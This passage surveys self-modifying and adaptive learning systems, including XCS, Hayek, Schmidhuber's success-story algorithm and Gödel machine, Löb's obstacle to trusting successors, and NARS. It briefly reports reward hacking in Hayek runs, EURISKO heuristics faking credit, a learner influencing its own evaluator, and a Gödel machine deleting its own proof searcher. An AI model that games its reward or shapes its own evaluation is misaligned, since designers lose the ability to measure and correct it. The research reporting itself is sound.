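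With at most 400 rules, XCS learns to answer nearly every six-bit string correctly within a few thousand trials. This accuracy is weaker evidence of effective genetic search than it appears, because Kovacs and Kerber, in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, stopped the system from adding any rules to its initial random population and still obtained high accuracy on small Boolean functions.

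Their result is less surprising given how many accurate rules the six-bit multiplexer allows. There are 3⁶, or 729, possible conditions, and 290 of them match only strings with the same answer, so about 40 percent of all possible rules are perfectly accurate before any breeding. A system can do well by reweighting the rules it started with. To show that breeding works, an experimenter has to check whether the rules themselves have become fewer and more general.

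### Long chains, noise and change

Long chains of actions remain difficult for XCS because distant rewards make all predictions small. If value falls by 30 percent per step, then ten steps from a reward of 1,000 the right move is worth 28, and a move in the wrong direction, which adds two steps, is worth 14. A rule that recommends the right move in one such place and the wrong move in another predicts 21 for both. It is off by 7 each time, so with a tolerance of 10, XCS rates it as fully accurate.

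A smaller tolerance would penalise this rule, but in a noisy environment it would also penalise correct rules. If the best available action has an equal chance of earning a reward of 1,000 or nothing, its rule has a prediction and an error of about 500, just like the overgeneral rule for A and B. The first rule's error comes from chance and the second's from lumping two states together, but the update equations treat both the same way, so a tolerance high enough to accept the correct rule would also accept the overgeneral one.

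A change in the environment causes a similar confusion. Lecture slides from Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* list poor handling of noisy and changing environments among the faults of ZCS, Wilson's simpler predecessor to XCS, that led to the new design. XCS still needs time to adjust. Suppose β is 0.2 and a payoff drops permanently from 1,000 to 600. The error of a rule that had predicted the old payoff perfectly rises to 80 after one payoff and peaks at about 164. It takes 25 payoffs to fall below 10 again, even if the rule's action was the best one throughout. Because fitness is relative, the effect is smaller when all the competing rules have the same outdated prediction.

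### Hayek: property rights instead of accuracy

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, kept Holland's idea of an economy of rules but changed how that economy works. In a classifier system, many rules can be active when a reward arrives, and they share it, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because no one owns it.

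Their system, Hayek, named after the economist, consists of small programs called agents, each with its own wealth. Only one agent at a time owns the right to act. In each auction, every agent calculates a bid from the current situation. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward as well as the next winner's bid. An agent that buys control for 60, improves the situation and sells it for 75 earns 15.

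Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves and give each copy starting capital in return for a share of its profits. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting capital.

Trades between agents neither create nor destroy money, apart from a small tax on computing time. The current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Agents that make bad trades go broke. If agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward from the outside world.

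These rules eliminate the overgeneral rule without measuring its accuracy. Suppose an agent always takes action 1 and bids 300. It earns 700 in A and loses 300 in B, so it profits overall. But the profit attracts a competitor that bids 900 in A only. The first agent is left with B, loses 300 every time it wins the bidding there, and soon disappears.

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system had to copy the colours of the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time and using the other two stacks as working space. It received a reward only for a complete copy. In their best run, Hayek solved almost 90 percent of problems with 200 blocks in the first stack, after about a week of training on a computer of the time. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on each of these problems. A neural network solved problems with at most eight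 blocks, on an easier version of the task.

The researchers had given Hayek a function, NumCorrect, that counts the blocks that are already correct. This helps a lot, because the puzzle's main difficulty is recognising progress. Without NumCorrect, Hayek evolved an approximation of it and solved problems of about 50 blocks. With an extra random-choice instruction, it found the exact function, but this took so much computing time that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

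The best evidence for the property rules comes from runs that broke them. When Baum and Durdanovic allowed agents to create money, the system learned to exploit the flaw instead of solving the puzzle, a clear case of reward hacking. When money leaked out too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random agents. In other runs they changed only the auction, choosing the winner at random in proportion to its bid, as ZCS does, and the system never solved more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect. One possible reason, illustrated by the 57 percent in the example above, is that random choice lets a bad agent keep collecting income that a better one should have taken.

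Hayek was less successful at learning how to revise itself. In some runs, special agents wrote or modified other agents and received part of their profits. These runs performed 30 to 50 percent better than a control that replaced the new agents with random mutations. But matching and rewriting code was so slow that the system did no better than the simpler version. On Rubik's cube, Hayek learned in one experiment to solve 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter turns and 40 percent of those scrambled with 30, but in every set-up it stopped improving after a few days.

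### Recent classifier systems

Recent work has concentrated on single-step tasks, where credit does not have to travel along a chain. XCSF, Wilson's 2002 version of XCS for estimating numerical functions, is widely used. Each of its rules covers a region of the possible inputs and contains a simple formula for that region. *X-KAN* replaces the formulas with small neural networks, and an evolutionary algorithm sets the region where each network applies.

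The scoring has changed little. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes an XCSF that keeps a running average of each rule's error and compares it with a fixed tolerance. Fitness also depends on how many copies of a rule the store holds. When the store is full, the system chooses rules to delete by weighted random selection.

Researchers also still use the multiplexer. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) includes an 11-bit version with 6,000 examples and real-number inputs instead of 0s and 1s. It averages results over 30 runs and includes a held-out test, which is missing when a system is scored on the same 64 strings over and over.

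## Schmidhuber's two rules for accepting a self-modification: undo it if it did not pay, or prove it first

In some runs of Hayek, agents that wrote other agents received a share of the profits of the agents they wrote. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, also wanted to reward changes for the later learning they made possible, and proposed two rules for doing so. A system using the success-story algorithm, which he developed in the 1990s, makes a change immediately and later undoes it if reward has not arrived faster since. A Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, makes a change only after proving that it is worthwhile.

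### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that has a single life with no restarts. It stores its hypotheses in a policy, which in their experiments is a table of probabilities for choosing the next instruction. Some instructions act on the world, and others can change the table. The table also determines how often the learner uses the table-changing instructions, so one change can affect how later changes are made.

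Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The stack also records the time and the total reward at which each batch of changes began. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the starting times of the changes still in force. After each evaluation, the following must hold:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)]/(t − t_V).

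The first fraction is the average reward per unit of time over the system's whole life, and each later fraction is the average since a given change. The algorithm checks the most recent change first. If the average since that change is not higher than the average since the previous change, the algorithm restores the old values and checks the next change down. It stops when a change passes or the stack is empty.

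Suppose the learner makes change A at time 100, when its total reward is 20, and change B at time 200, when the total is 50. At time 300 the total is 75.

| Period | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 75 | 300 | 0.25 |
| Since change A | 55 | 200 | 0.275 |
| Since change B | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |

The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the lifetime rate, so the algorithm keeps A. The learner continues from time 300 with the policy it had just before B.

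The learner's average reward was 0.2 per step before A, 0.3 between A and B, and 0.25 after B. A change is kept only if the average reward is higher in the stretch after it than in the stretch before it. B fails this test and is undone, so everything from time 100 onwards, including the 100 steps spent under B, then counts as the stretch after A.

### Credit for preparing later gains

This way of counting lets the algorithm keep a change that helps only indirectly. Suppose A brings no gain by itself, so reward stays at 0.2 per step, but A makes the learner more likely to try B, which raises the rate to 0.5 at time 200. At time 300 the total reward is 90, and the average per step is 0.3 since the start, 0.35 since A and 0.5 since B. Because these rates increase, the algorithm keeps both changes. It passes credit back along a chain of learning steps, much as the bucket brigade does along a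 chain of actions.

The numbers would be the same if A had nothing to do with B, so a useless change can be kept because a good one followed it. A good change can also be undone because of a bad one after it. In the original example, suppose the learner earns only 5 units after B instead of 25. The rate since A is then 0.175, below the lifetime rate of 0.183, and the algorithm undoes both A and B, although A had raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.3. Undoing A is reasonable if A led to B, but not if B was unrelated to it.

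The timing of evaluations also matters. In the example where A prepares the way for B, an evaluation at time 200 would have removed A before B could happen, because the reward rate was the same before and after A. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore let the policy influence when evaluations occur. In one design, an instruction postpones the next evaluation until a certain number of further rewards have arrived.

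This gives the policy some control over its own evaluator. A change that stopped all reward would also stop the evaluations, so the learner could not undo it. The design reduces this danger by keeping every probability in the table above 0.001, so the learner can still find a reward by chance, though it may take a long time.

### An experiment in a maze

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm in a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. To reach the goals, the learner had to find short programs made of instructions such as "walk until the way is blocked, then turn left". It used Levin search, which tries many programs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. When a program succeeded, a fixed procedure raised the probabilities of its instructions. The success-story algorithm could undo these increases.

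In each of the first ten rounds, the learner had to find goals 1 to 4. It then had ten rounds with goals 1 to 5, ten with goals 1 to 6 and ten with all seven. In one version the learner reset its probabilities whenever the set of goals grew, and in another it kept them. The table gives the total number of steps over all 40 rounds.

| | Probabilities reset | Probabilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Without undoing | 1.67 million | 1.82 million |
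| With undoing | 1.05 million | 0.87 million |

Keeping its experience at each new set of goals, rather than throwing it away, improved the learner's results with the success-story algorithm and slightly worsened them without it. At the end of the run that kept its probabilities, 63 changes were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without undoing.

This helped after goal 5. The learner had found the simplest program for that goal and favoured its instructions so strongly that it had trouble finding goal 6, which needed a jump instruction in the last position. As time passed without new rewards, the average reward since the recent changes dropped, so the algorithm undid some of those changes. Jump instructions became more likely again, and the learner found goal 6 sooner.

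Undoing also allowed faster revision, because a system that can restore what it has lost can risk reacting more strongly to each result. When the learner kept its probabilities, the best learning rate was 0.05 without the algorithm and 0.2 with it. If nine instructions start out equally likely, a single success raises an instruction's probability from 0.11 to 0.16 at the lower rate and to 0.29 at the higher one.

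Most of the improvement over plain search came from learning rather than from undoing. Without any learning, Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals. In its first round with all seven, the learner that kept its probabilities needed 289,000 steps without undoing and 230,000 with it. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each method on the same maze and goals that they used for the comparison, and they did not report how much the totals varied between runs.

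Another experiment let the policy change itself through its own instructions. The learner received numbers x, y and z and had to calculate x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of that result. After about 100 million trials it had learned to calculate the eighth power by squaring three times. It had changed its table about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those changes survived. It used table-changing instructions much more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn.

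Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. This comparison is weak because the learner also benefited from tasks that grew gradually harder. The researchers admit that it is hard to tell how much the learner used its self-changing instructions to get better at using those same instructions.

### Luck and a changing world

The algorithm judges each change from a single history. Suppose every step brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and after 100 steps the learner makes a change that has no effect. If the algorithm evaluates the change after another 100 steps, it passes with probability 0.47.

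Later evaluations may not correct the mistake, because they all use the same 100 steps before the change as the basis of comparison. If those steps happened to bring only 40 rewards, the change is kept as long as the average reward per step since the change stays above 0.4. The true rate is 0.5, so a useless change that survives the first few evaluations will probably never be undone.

An easier environment has the same effect, because the algorithm credits a change if rewards become more common just after it. If rewards become rarer, the algorithm may undo a good change. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that their method makes little sense in a world where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

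The success-story algorithm deals with luck by never treating a change as permanently safe. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, adds that the learner automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. Longer evaluations reduce the effect of chance, but the learner has to discover the value of waiting from the same single history. Waiting also cannot separate the effect of a change from the effect of the environment becoming easier at the same time. To separate them, the system would have to run the old and new policies side by side on the same tasks.

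### The Gödel machine

A system can undo a change only if it survives the change. A robot that drives off a cliff can't restore its old policy. Some behaviours also take a whole lifetime to evaluate, so a learner could test only one of them. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) therefore proposed replacing such tests with proofs of what their results would be.

A Gödel machine divides its time between an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it uses without proving them. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources each operation uses, which events count as rewards, what the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial program. The axioms also include the rules of arithmetic and probability and a utility function, usually the expected total reward over the machine's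 remaining life.

The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only if it is an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines or a direct reading of the machine's memory. They can also propose a rewrite, which is a program that would change the machine's code. The machine runs the rewrite only after proving a "target theorem", which in simplified notation is

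u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁),

where u is expected utility and t₁ is a moment in the near future. The time matters because finding and checking the proof also takes time, and a rewrite that was worth making a minute ago may no longer be.

The machine does not have to calculate both sides exactly. To justify making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, for instance, it might be enough to prove that the edit would save more time over a long lifetime than it takes to make.

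In a Gödel machine, a rewrite may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms or even the utility function, although a new utility function has to be better according to the old one. EURISKO needed a permanent layer of protected code to stop heuristics such as H59 from faking their credit. A Gödel machine leaves nearly all its software open to change, but only a rewrite that has passed the proof test can change the important parts. The clock and the inputs are exceptions, because the hardware sets them directly.

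### What the global optimality theorem says

A system that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a Gödel machine avoids this. If it runs a rewrite after proving the target theorem, running that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof is short because the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of waiting. Suppose a rewrite is worth 110 units of expected reward and would end the search. If leaving the program alone is worth 120, because the searcher will probably find something better, the target theorem is false and the machine should not be able to prove it. If leaving the program alone is worth 105, the machine can make the rewrite, provided it finds a proof.

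The theorem assumes that the designer can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the axioms are sound, so that everything the machine proves from them is true. Axioms that give the wrong capacity for a robot's battery can be consistent and still allow a valid proof that a harmful rewrite would increase utility.

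"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the present program would otherwise do. If the machine's proof searcher is poor, that standard is low. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove to be worthwhile.

### How much can such a machine prove?

Proving the target theorem is difficult because the machine has to reason about the rest of its life, including all the rewrites it might find if it kept searching. Schmidhuber replies that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. He gives the example of a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and whose local shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should leave now without first finding the best route to the supermarket.

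The example is convincing partly because people assume many things, for example that the shop has food and the road is open. A Gödel machine would need axioms from which it could derive these assumptions, or at least their probabilities.

Finding the proof may also take too long. Schmidhuber describes an initial searcher that divides its time among proof-writing programs in proportion to their probability. It is slower than the best of these programs by a constant factor equal to one divided by that program's probability. For a 50-bit program with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, the factor is about 10¹⁵. The machine could later replace this searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that the switch is worthwhile.

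Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that in some environments it will never prove a target theorem. He argues that it will at least never do worse than its initial strategy. The claim is true only if the initial strategy includes the time spent searching for proofs. If half the computing time goes to a search that finds nothing, the problem solver has only the other half. The 2003 paper reports no working machine, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with benchmark tests.

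### When the axioms are wrong

A false axiom can let the machine prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Suppose the machine has an axiom that a sensor never reads zero, then reads a zero from that sensor and adds the observation to its proof. The proof now contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem.

Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version, which he considers more realistic because all physical hardware makes errors. If the axiom gives a zero a very low probability instead of ruling it out, observing one does not contradict the axiom. This makes the machine less fragile, but its probabilities still come from axioms. If those axioms are badly wrong, the machine can correctly derive that a harmful rewrite has the higher expected utility.

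A proof does not protect against a poorly chosen utility function either. Schmidhuber points out that if repeating one pleasurable action forever earns the most reward, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher that could have reversed the decision. A designer who wanted the reward to measure something else would call this reward hacking, but the machine would have proved that it was the right choice under its utility function.

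### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even with perfect axioms, a machine has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show this for an agent very similar to a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action. A component that the agent does not fully trust can suggest another action, but must supply a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the suggested action.

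Suppose the suggested action is to become a slightly improved agent that works in the same way. The argument for this seems simple. The new agent will depart from its default action only when it has proved that the alternative is at least as good, and what it proves is true, so it will never do worse than its default.

The difficulty is proving that whatever the successor proves is true. Suppose the agent and its successor use the same system of axioms and rules, T. The agent would have to prove in T that, for any statement, if T proves it, then it is true. For the statement 0 = 1, this means proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

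By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only if T can already prove the statement. The agent therefore can't use general trust in T to learn anything new about its successor. It would have to prove directly that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the default, but that claim is usually false.

The obstacle does not rule out a rewrite whose benefits the agent can prove without relying on the successor's later proofs. But an agent most needs to trust its successor when the successor is more capable. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself when it cannot work out each of those versions' decisions in advance.

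Adding an axiom that T is trustworthy makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that cannot trust its successor's proofs has to press the button now, so any solution to Löb's obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

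One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker set of axioms. T₀ is a standard set of axioms for mathematics, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can no longer justify a change in this way.

A better solution uses an endless sequence of sound systems. Each system can prove that the next is sound, but only for statements of the form "for every time n, something that a computer can check about the period up to n is true". An example is "for every time n, the agent has not destroyed the world by time n". If such a statement is false, it fails at some specific time. "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it. An agent using these systems can justify an unlimited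 series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares show that many utility functions fit the required form if the agent discounts future rewards and can compute all the relevant quantities.

Switching from proofs to probabilities does not necessarily remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues runs into nearly the same procrastination paradox. They grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that a self-improving system would probably still use it to check its successors' code.

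### Can self-modification extend what is computable?

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no tasks, a system cannot escape the limits of its original program by rewriting its solver, its evaluator and its method of improvement. If the whole process of rewriting and solving uses only the outside information that the system can consult, and always ends with the right answer, then some fixed program with access to the same information can do the same task.

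The proof uses a fixed program to simulate the changing system. The program stores the system as data, carries out each rewrite and then runs the resulting solver. This works for any number of rewrites, even if they change the rewriting procedure itself. So if A adds only what a computer could work out alone, no amount of self-modification will produce a program that can determine whether any given program halts.

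The argument requires the system to choose its rewrites by a procedure that a computer can follow. A trivial program can print the right answer to any single question, even if no program can answer all questions of that kind. The hard part is choosing the right program for each question. If an outside source supplied these choices, the system might compute more than it could before, but the gain would come from the source. A fixed, finite set of training data cannot extend what the system can compute, because a programmer could have included the data in the original program.

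Lu's theorem does not account for time or memory, so it sets no limit on practical improvement. A system that could already work out every answer slowly can respond to familiar questions much faster by storing more and more answers in a table. In one of Lu's experiments, a program used a teacher's answers to twelve questions to identify a rule, and the order of the questions determined how early it could settle other cases. After the mix of cases changed, a program that revised its list of questions had settled an average of 50 percent of cases during the questioning, compared with 9 percent for one with a fixed list. But a simple method that chose each question from the current sample reached 53 percent in about a ninth of the computing time.

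Lu applies a classical result about systems that may revise their answers. Such a system can start by answering that a given program runs forever and change that answer if the program halts. It revises its answer at most once per program and is eventually right. But while the answer is still "runs forever", the program may yet halt, and no general procedure can determine whether it will.

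## NARS: beliefs that carry a count of their evidence

A Gödel machine is only as reliable as its axioms. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, designed a reasoning system that has no axioms about the world. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, goes back to his 1995 doctoral thesis. New evidence can change any of the system's beliefs about the world, and each belief carries a measure of the evidence behind it.

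Wang assumes that an intelligent system always has too little knowledge and too few resources. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, divides this assumption into three conditions. The system is finite, with limited memory and speed. It works in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and must be finished within a time limit. It is open, meaning it must accept any statement its language can express, including one that contradicts its existing beliefs. Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence* defends this assumption as realistic because no system controls what happens around it or when a new goal will arise. Kristinn Thórisson, one of the developers of the learning system AERA, works from the same assumption in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020).

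### Frequency and confidence

Let w be the amount of evidence about a statement and w+ the part that supports it. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, attaches two numbers to each belief:

frequency f = w+/w

confidence c = w/(w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, usually 1. For the statement "ravens are black", a black raven adds 1 to both w+ and w, a white raven adds 1 to w only, and a green apple adds nothing. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it.

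Suppose a robot believes that pressing a button opens a door, and this has worked nine times in ten. Then the button fails five times in a row. NARS adds the new evidence to the old.

| | w+ | w | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten trials | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Five failures | 0 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Pooled | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The frequency has fallen because the button has proved unreliable, but the confidence has risen because the robot has more evidence. Confidence measures how firmly the evidence fixes the frequency, not the probability that the button works. After ten trials, one more would put the frequency at either 0.82 or 0.91. After fifteen, one more would put it at either 0.56 or 0.63, which is a narrower range.

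Wang (2011), in *Formalization of Evidence*, argues that a degree of belief expressed as a single number lacks the information needed to revise it. A degree of 0.9 might stand for 9 successes in 10 trials or for 900 in 1,000. Five more failures would lower the first to 0.60 but leave the second at almost 0.90.

To choose between different statements, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation,

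e = c(f − ½) + ½,

which pulls the frequency towards one half when there is little evidence. A rule that has worked in its only trial has an expectation of 0.75. The rule with nine successes in ten has 0.86, so NARS prefers it despite its lower frequency.

Adding a new hypothesis is easier in NARS than in a store that follows Bayes' rule, where its probability must come from existing hypotheses. digikar99 (2025) points out in the blog post *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory* that NARS describes each belief independently of the others. Adding a hypothesis therefore leaves its rivals unchanged. NARS counts the observations that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it, but with k = 1 the first pair of observations supplies less than one unit of evidence, so the hypothesis starts with a confidence below 0.5.

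### What "true" means

Wang first tried the usual account of truth in mathematical logic, in which a statement is true if it matches a fact in some model of the world. But that model belongs to the designer, and the system may not have access to it. Wang also argues that if "true" meant that a statement agrees with reality and no new knowledge could overturn it, an open system could never call any statement about the world true.

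He therefore defines a statement as true to the degree that it is supported by the system's experience, which is the stream of sentences the system has received. The only exceptions are statements such as "ravens are ravens", which are true by definition.

As a result, NARS can be very confident and wrong. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, then after 1,000 readings the statement "the room is at 20 degrees" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.999, even if the room is freezing. According to *Measurements of Uncertainty*, a set of Temple University course notes, high confidence means that further evidence will change the frequency less, not that the statement is closer to reality. NARS can still use the belief to predict the thermometer's next reading, but not the room's temperature, and it would need a second thermometer to expose the error.

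### Counting each observation once

A system can add two bodies of evidence together only if they are separate. Suppose it receives a report that the roads are icy and infers that the buses will be late. From that prediction, it then infers that the roads are icy. If it pooled this conclusion with the original report, it would count one observation twice, and it could repeat the loop until it was almost certain.

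NARS prevents this with stamps. Each input has a serial number, and each conclusion's stamp lists the numbers of the inputs it came from. If two beliefs have stamps that share a number, NARS does not pool the beliefs or use them together to draw a further conclusion. If they are rival estimates of the same statement, it uses the one with higher confidence.

Stamps have a maximum length, so the stamp on a conclusion drawn from many inputs may omit some of their serial numbers. NARS may then fail to detect that two beliefs share evidence. Wang considers this undesirable but inevitable for a system with limited resources. Stamps also do not show whether separate inputs have a common source. If ten people repeat one rumour, NARS gives their reports ten serial numbers and counts ten pieces of evidence.

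### Priority and forgetting

A finite system that keeps receiving input has to forget. *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) describes how OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), an implementation of NARS that Hammer develops, does this. New inputs and conclusions enter a fixed-size queue, each with a priority. ONA selects only a minority for further reasoning, and newer items with higher priority push out most of the rest.

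Goals compete in the same way. If ONA cannot reach a goal in one step, it derives subgoals from the conditions of rules that lead to the goal. A subgoal's priority is its parent's priority multiplied by an estimate of how well the subgoal serves the parent, so long and doubtful plans tend to drop out of the queue.

Long-term memory holds rules such as "if the ball is to the left and the bat moves left, the bat will line up with the ball". For each outcome, ONA keeps a fixed number of rules, ranks them by expectation and deletes the weakest. This keeps the search for an action short, but it can also lock in old rules. A rule with one success has an expectation of at most 0.75. If all the stored rules for an outcome are already above 0.75, ONA would delete the new rule and its evidence, and the next success would start the count from zero.

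### Events fade, but rules do not

ONA learns rules and assigns credit from the order and timing of events. When B follows A, it adds evidence to the rule "A leads to B", and it adds less if the gap is longer. ONA multiplies an event's confidence by a factor β for each time step that passes. Suppose β is 0.8 and each event has a confidence of 0.9. If food appears one step after the robot pulls a lever, the rule gains 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65 units of evidence. If the food appears five steps later, the rule gains about 0.27.

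The same discount lowers confidence in observations as they age. If the robot saw an open door ten steps ago, its confidence in that observation has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.1, which is sensible because someone may have closed the door since.

The discount applies to dated events, not to the rules learned from them. NARS adds up the evidence for a rule, counting old evidence as much as new. After 1,000 confirmations of one unit each, it takes 1,001 equally weighted failures to bring the rule's frequency below one half. This is equivalent to the simple update rule described earlier, except that b, the speed of revision, is 1/(w + 1) and shrinks as evidence accumulates. If b were fixed at 0.05, 14 failures would be enough to bring the frequency below one half after the same 1,000 confirmations.

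The learning rate in NARS decays as evidence accumulates, although Hammer argues that a decaying rate does not suit a system that must keep adapting at the same speed. For a rule in constant use, there is little difference between a rate that decays with evidence and one that decays with time.

In ONA, failures can weigh even less than successes. Because it is unknown how long a predicted event will take to occur, the system adds a little negative evidence as soon as the rule's condition occurs, and a larger amount of positive evidence if the prediction comes true. Suppose these amounts are 0.1 and 0.6. A rule that is right half the time then has a frequency of 0.75, and after 1,000 successes it would take more than 5,000 failures to bring the frequency below one half.

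A better rule can take over long before that. Suppose an old rule with 1,000 confirmations now always fails, while a new rule always works, and each trial counts as one unit of evidence. If the system tries both equally often, the new rule has the higher expectation after 22 trials of each. But ONA normally acts on the rule with the highest expectation, and it explores less as that expectation rises, so it may take a long time to try the new rule 22 times.

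A designer could also cap the weight of past evidence. With a cap of 99 units, 69 failures would be enough to bring the old rule's frequency below one half. The frequency would then describe recent experience instead of all experience, which is probably what a robot in a changing world needs.

### Comparisons with Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Hammer compared it with ONA on three simple games, with ten runs of 10,000 steps for each method. In the robot game, a robot on a grid collects food and avoids walls.

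| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong, share of balls returned | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the stop action | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot, pieces of food collected | 91 | 87 |

The difference is large only in the first version of Pong, where the bat keeps moving until the player uses the stop action. What happens next can therefore depend on an action several steps back, but Q-learning assumes that it depends only on the current state and action. The Q-learner never learned to use the stop action properly, while ONA learned it in seven of its ten runs. The gap disappeared when Hammer removed the action, which is good evidence for his explanation. The Q-learner was also set to value a reward one step away at only a tenth of an immediate one, which may have held it back. The robot result is best treated as a tie, because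 Q-learning finishes slightly ahead in the text, but ONA is ahead in the table.

In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023) tested ONA and Q-learning on seven harder tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each. Q-learning did better on CliffWalking, Taxi and FlappyBird. ONA did better on four versions of FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a frozen grid. ONA solved the slippery versions, where a move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time, but Q-learning did not solve them reliably.

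The set-up did not consistently favour either method. ONA received a signal only when it completed a task, while the Q-learner also received the other rewards. In FlappyBird, the Q-learner's input combined two measurements into one sum, so different positions could look the same. The Q-learner still won that task. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson call the two methods comparable on average, but they present the results as curves without a table of scores. They also acknowledge that other settings might have helped the Q-learner. Hammer advised them and proofread the paper.

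*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly whether accumulated evidence keeps a system from adapting when conditions change. Eberding and colleagues trained five learners to balance a pole on a moving cart. Once a learner succeeded, they reversed the controls, and once it succeeded again, they restored them. Every learner's performance fell sharply at the first reversal. ONA relearned the task, so its accumulated evidence did not keep it from adapting. Eberding and colleagues conclude that only ONA did about as well after the controls were restored as it had originally. They also report that Q-learning and a neural-network version of it reached the success criterion faster after each change, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. ONA had only five runs, compared with 30 for most of the others, and it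 had an extra action that left the cart alone.

### Are the truth functions arbitrary?

The rule for pooling evidence follows directly from the definition of evidence, but the formulas for drawing new conclusions require more choices. From "A is a kind of B" and "B is a kind of C", NARS infers "A is a kind of C" with

f = f₁ × f₂ and c = f₁ × c₁ × f₂ × c₂.

To find such formulas, Wang first decides what the answer should be when every input is 0 or 1. He then usually picks the simplest logical expression that fits, and replaces each "and" with multiplication. But the answers at 0 and 1 don't determine the answers in between. Taking the smaller of f₁ and f₂ would give the same answers at 0 and 1, but when both are 0.5 it gives 0.5, while multiplication gives 0.25. Multiplication assumes that the inputs are independent. If half of all As are Bs and half of all Bs are Cs, the share of As that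 are Cs could be anything from none to all.

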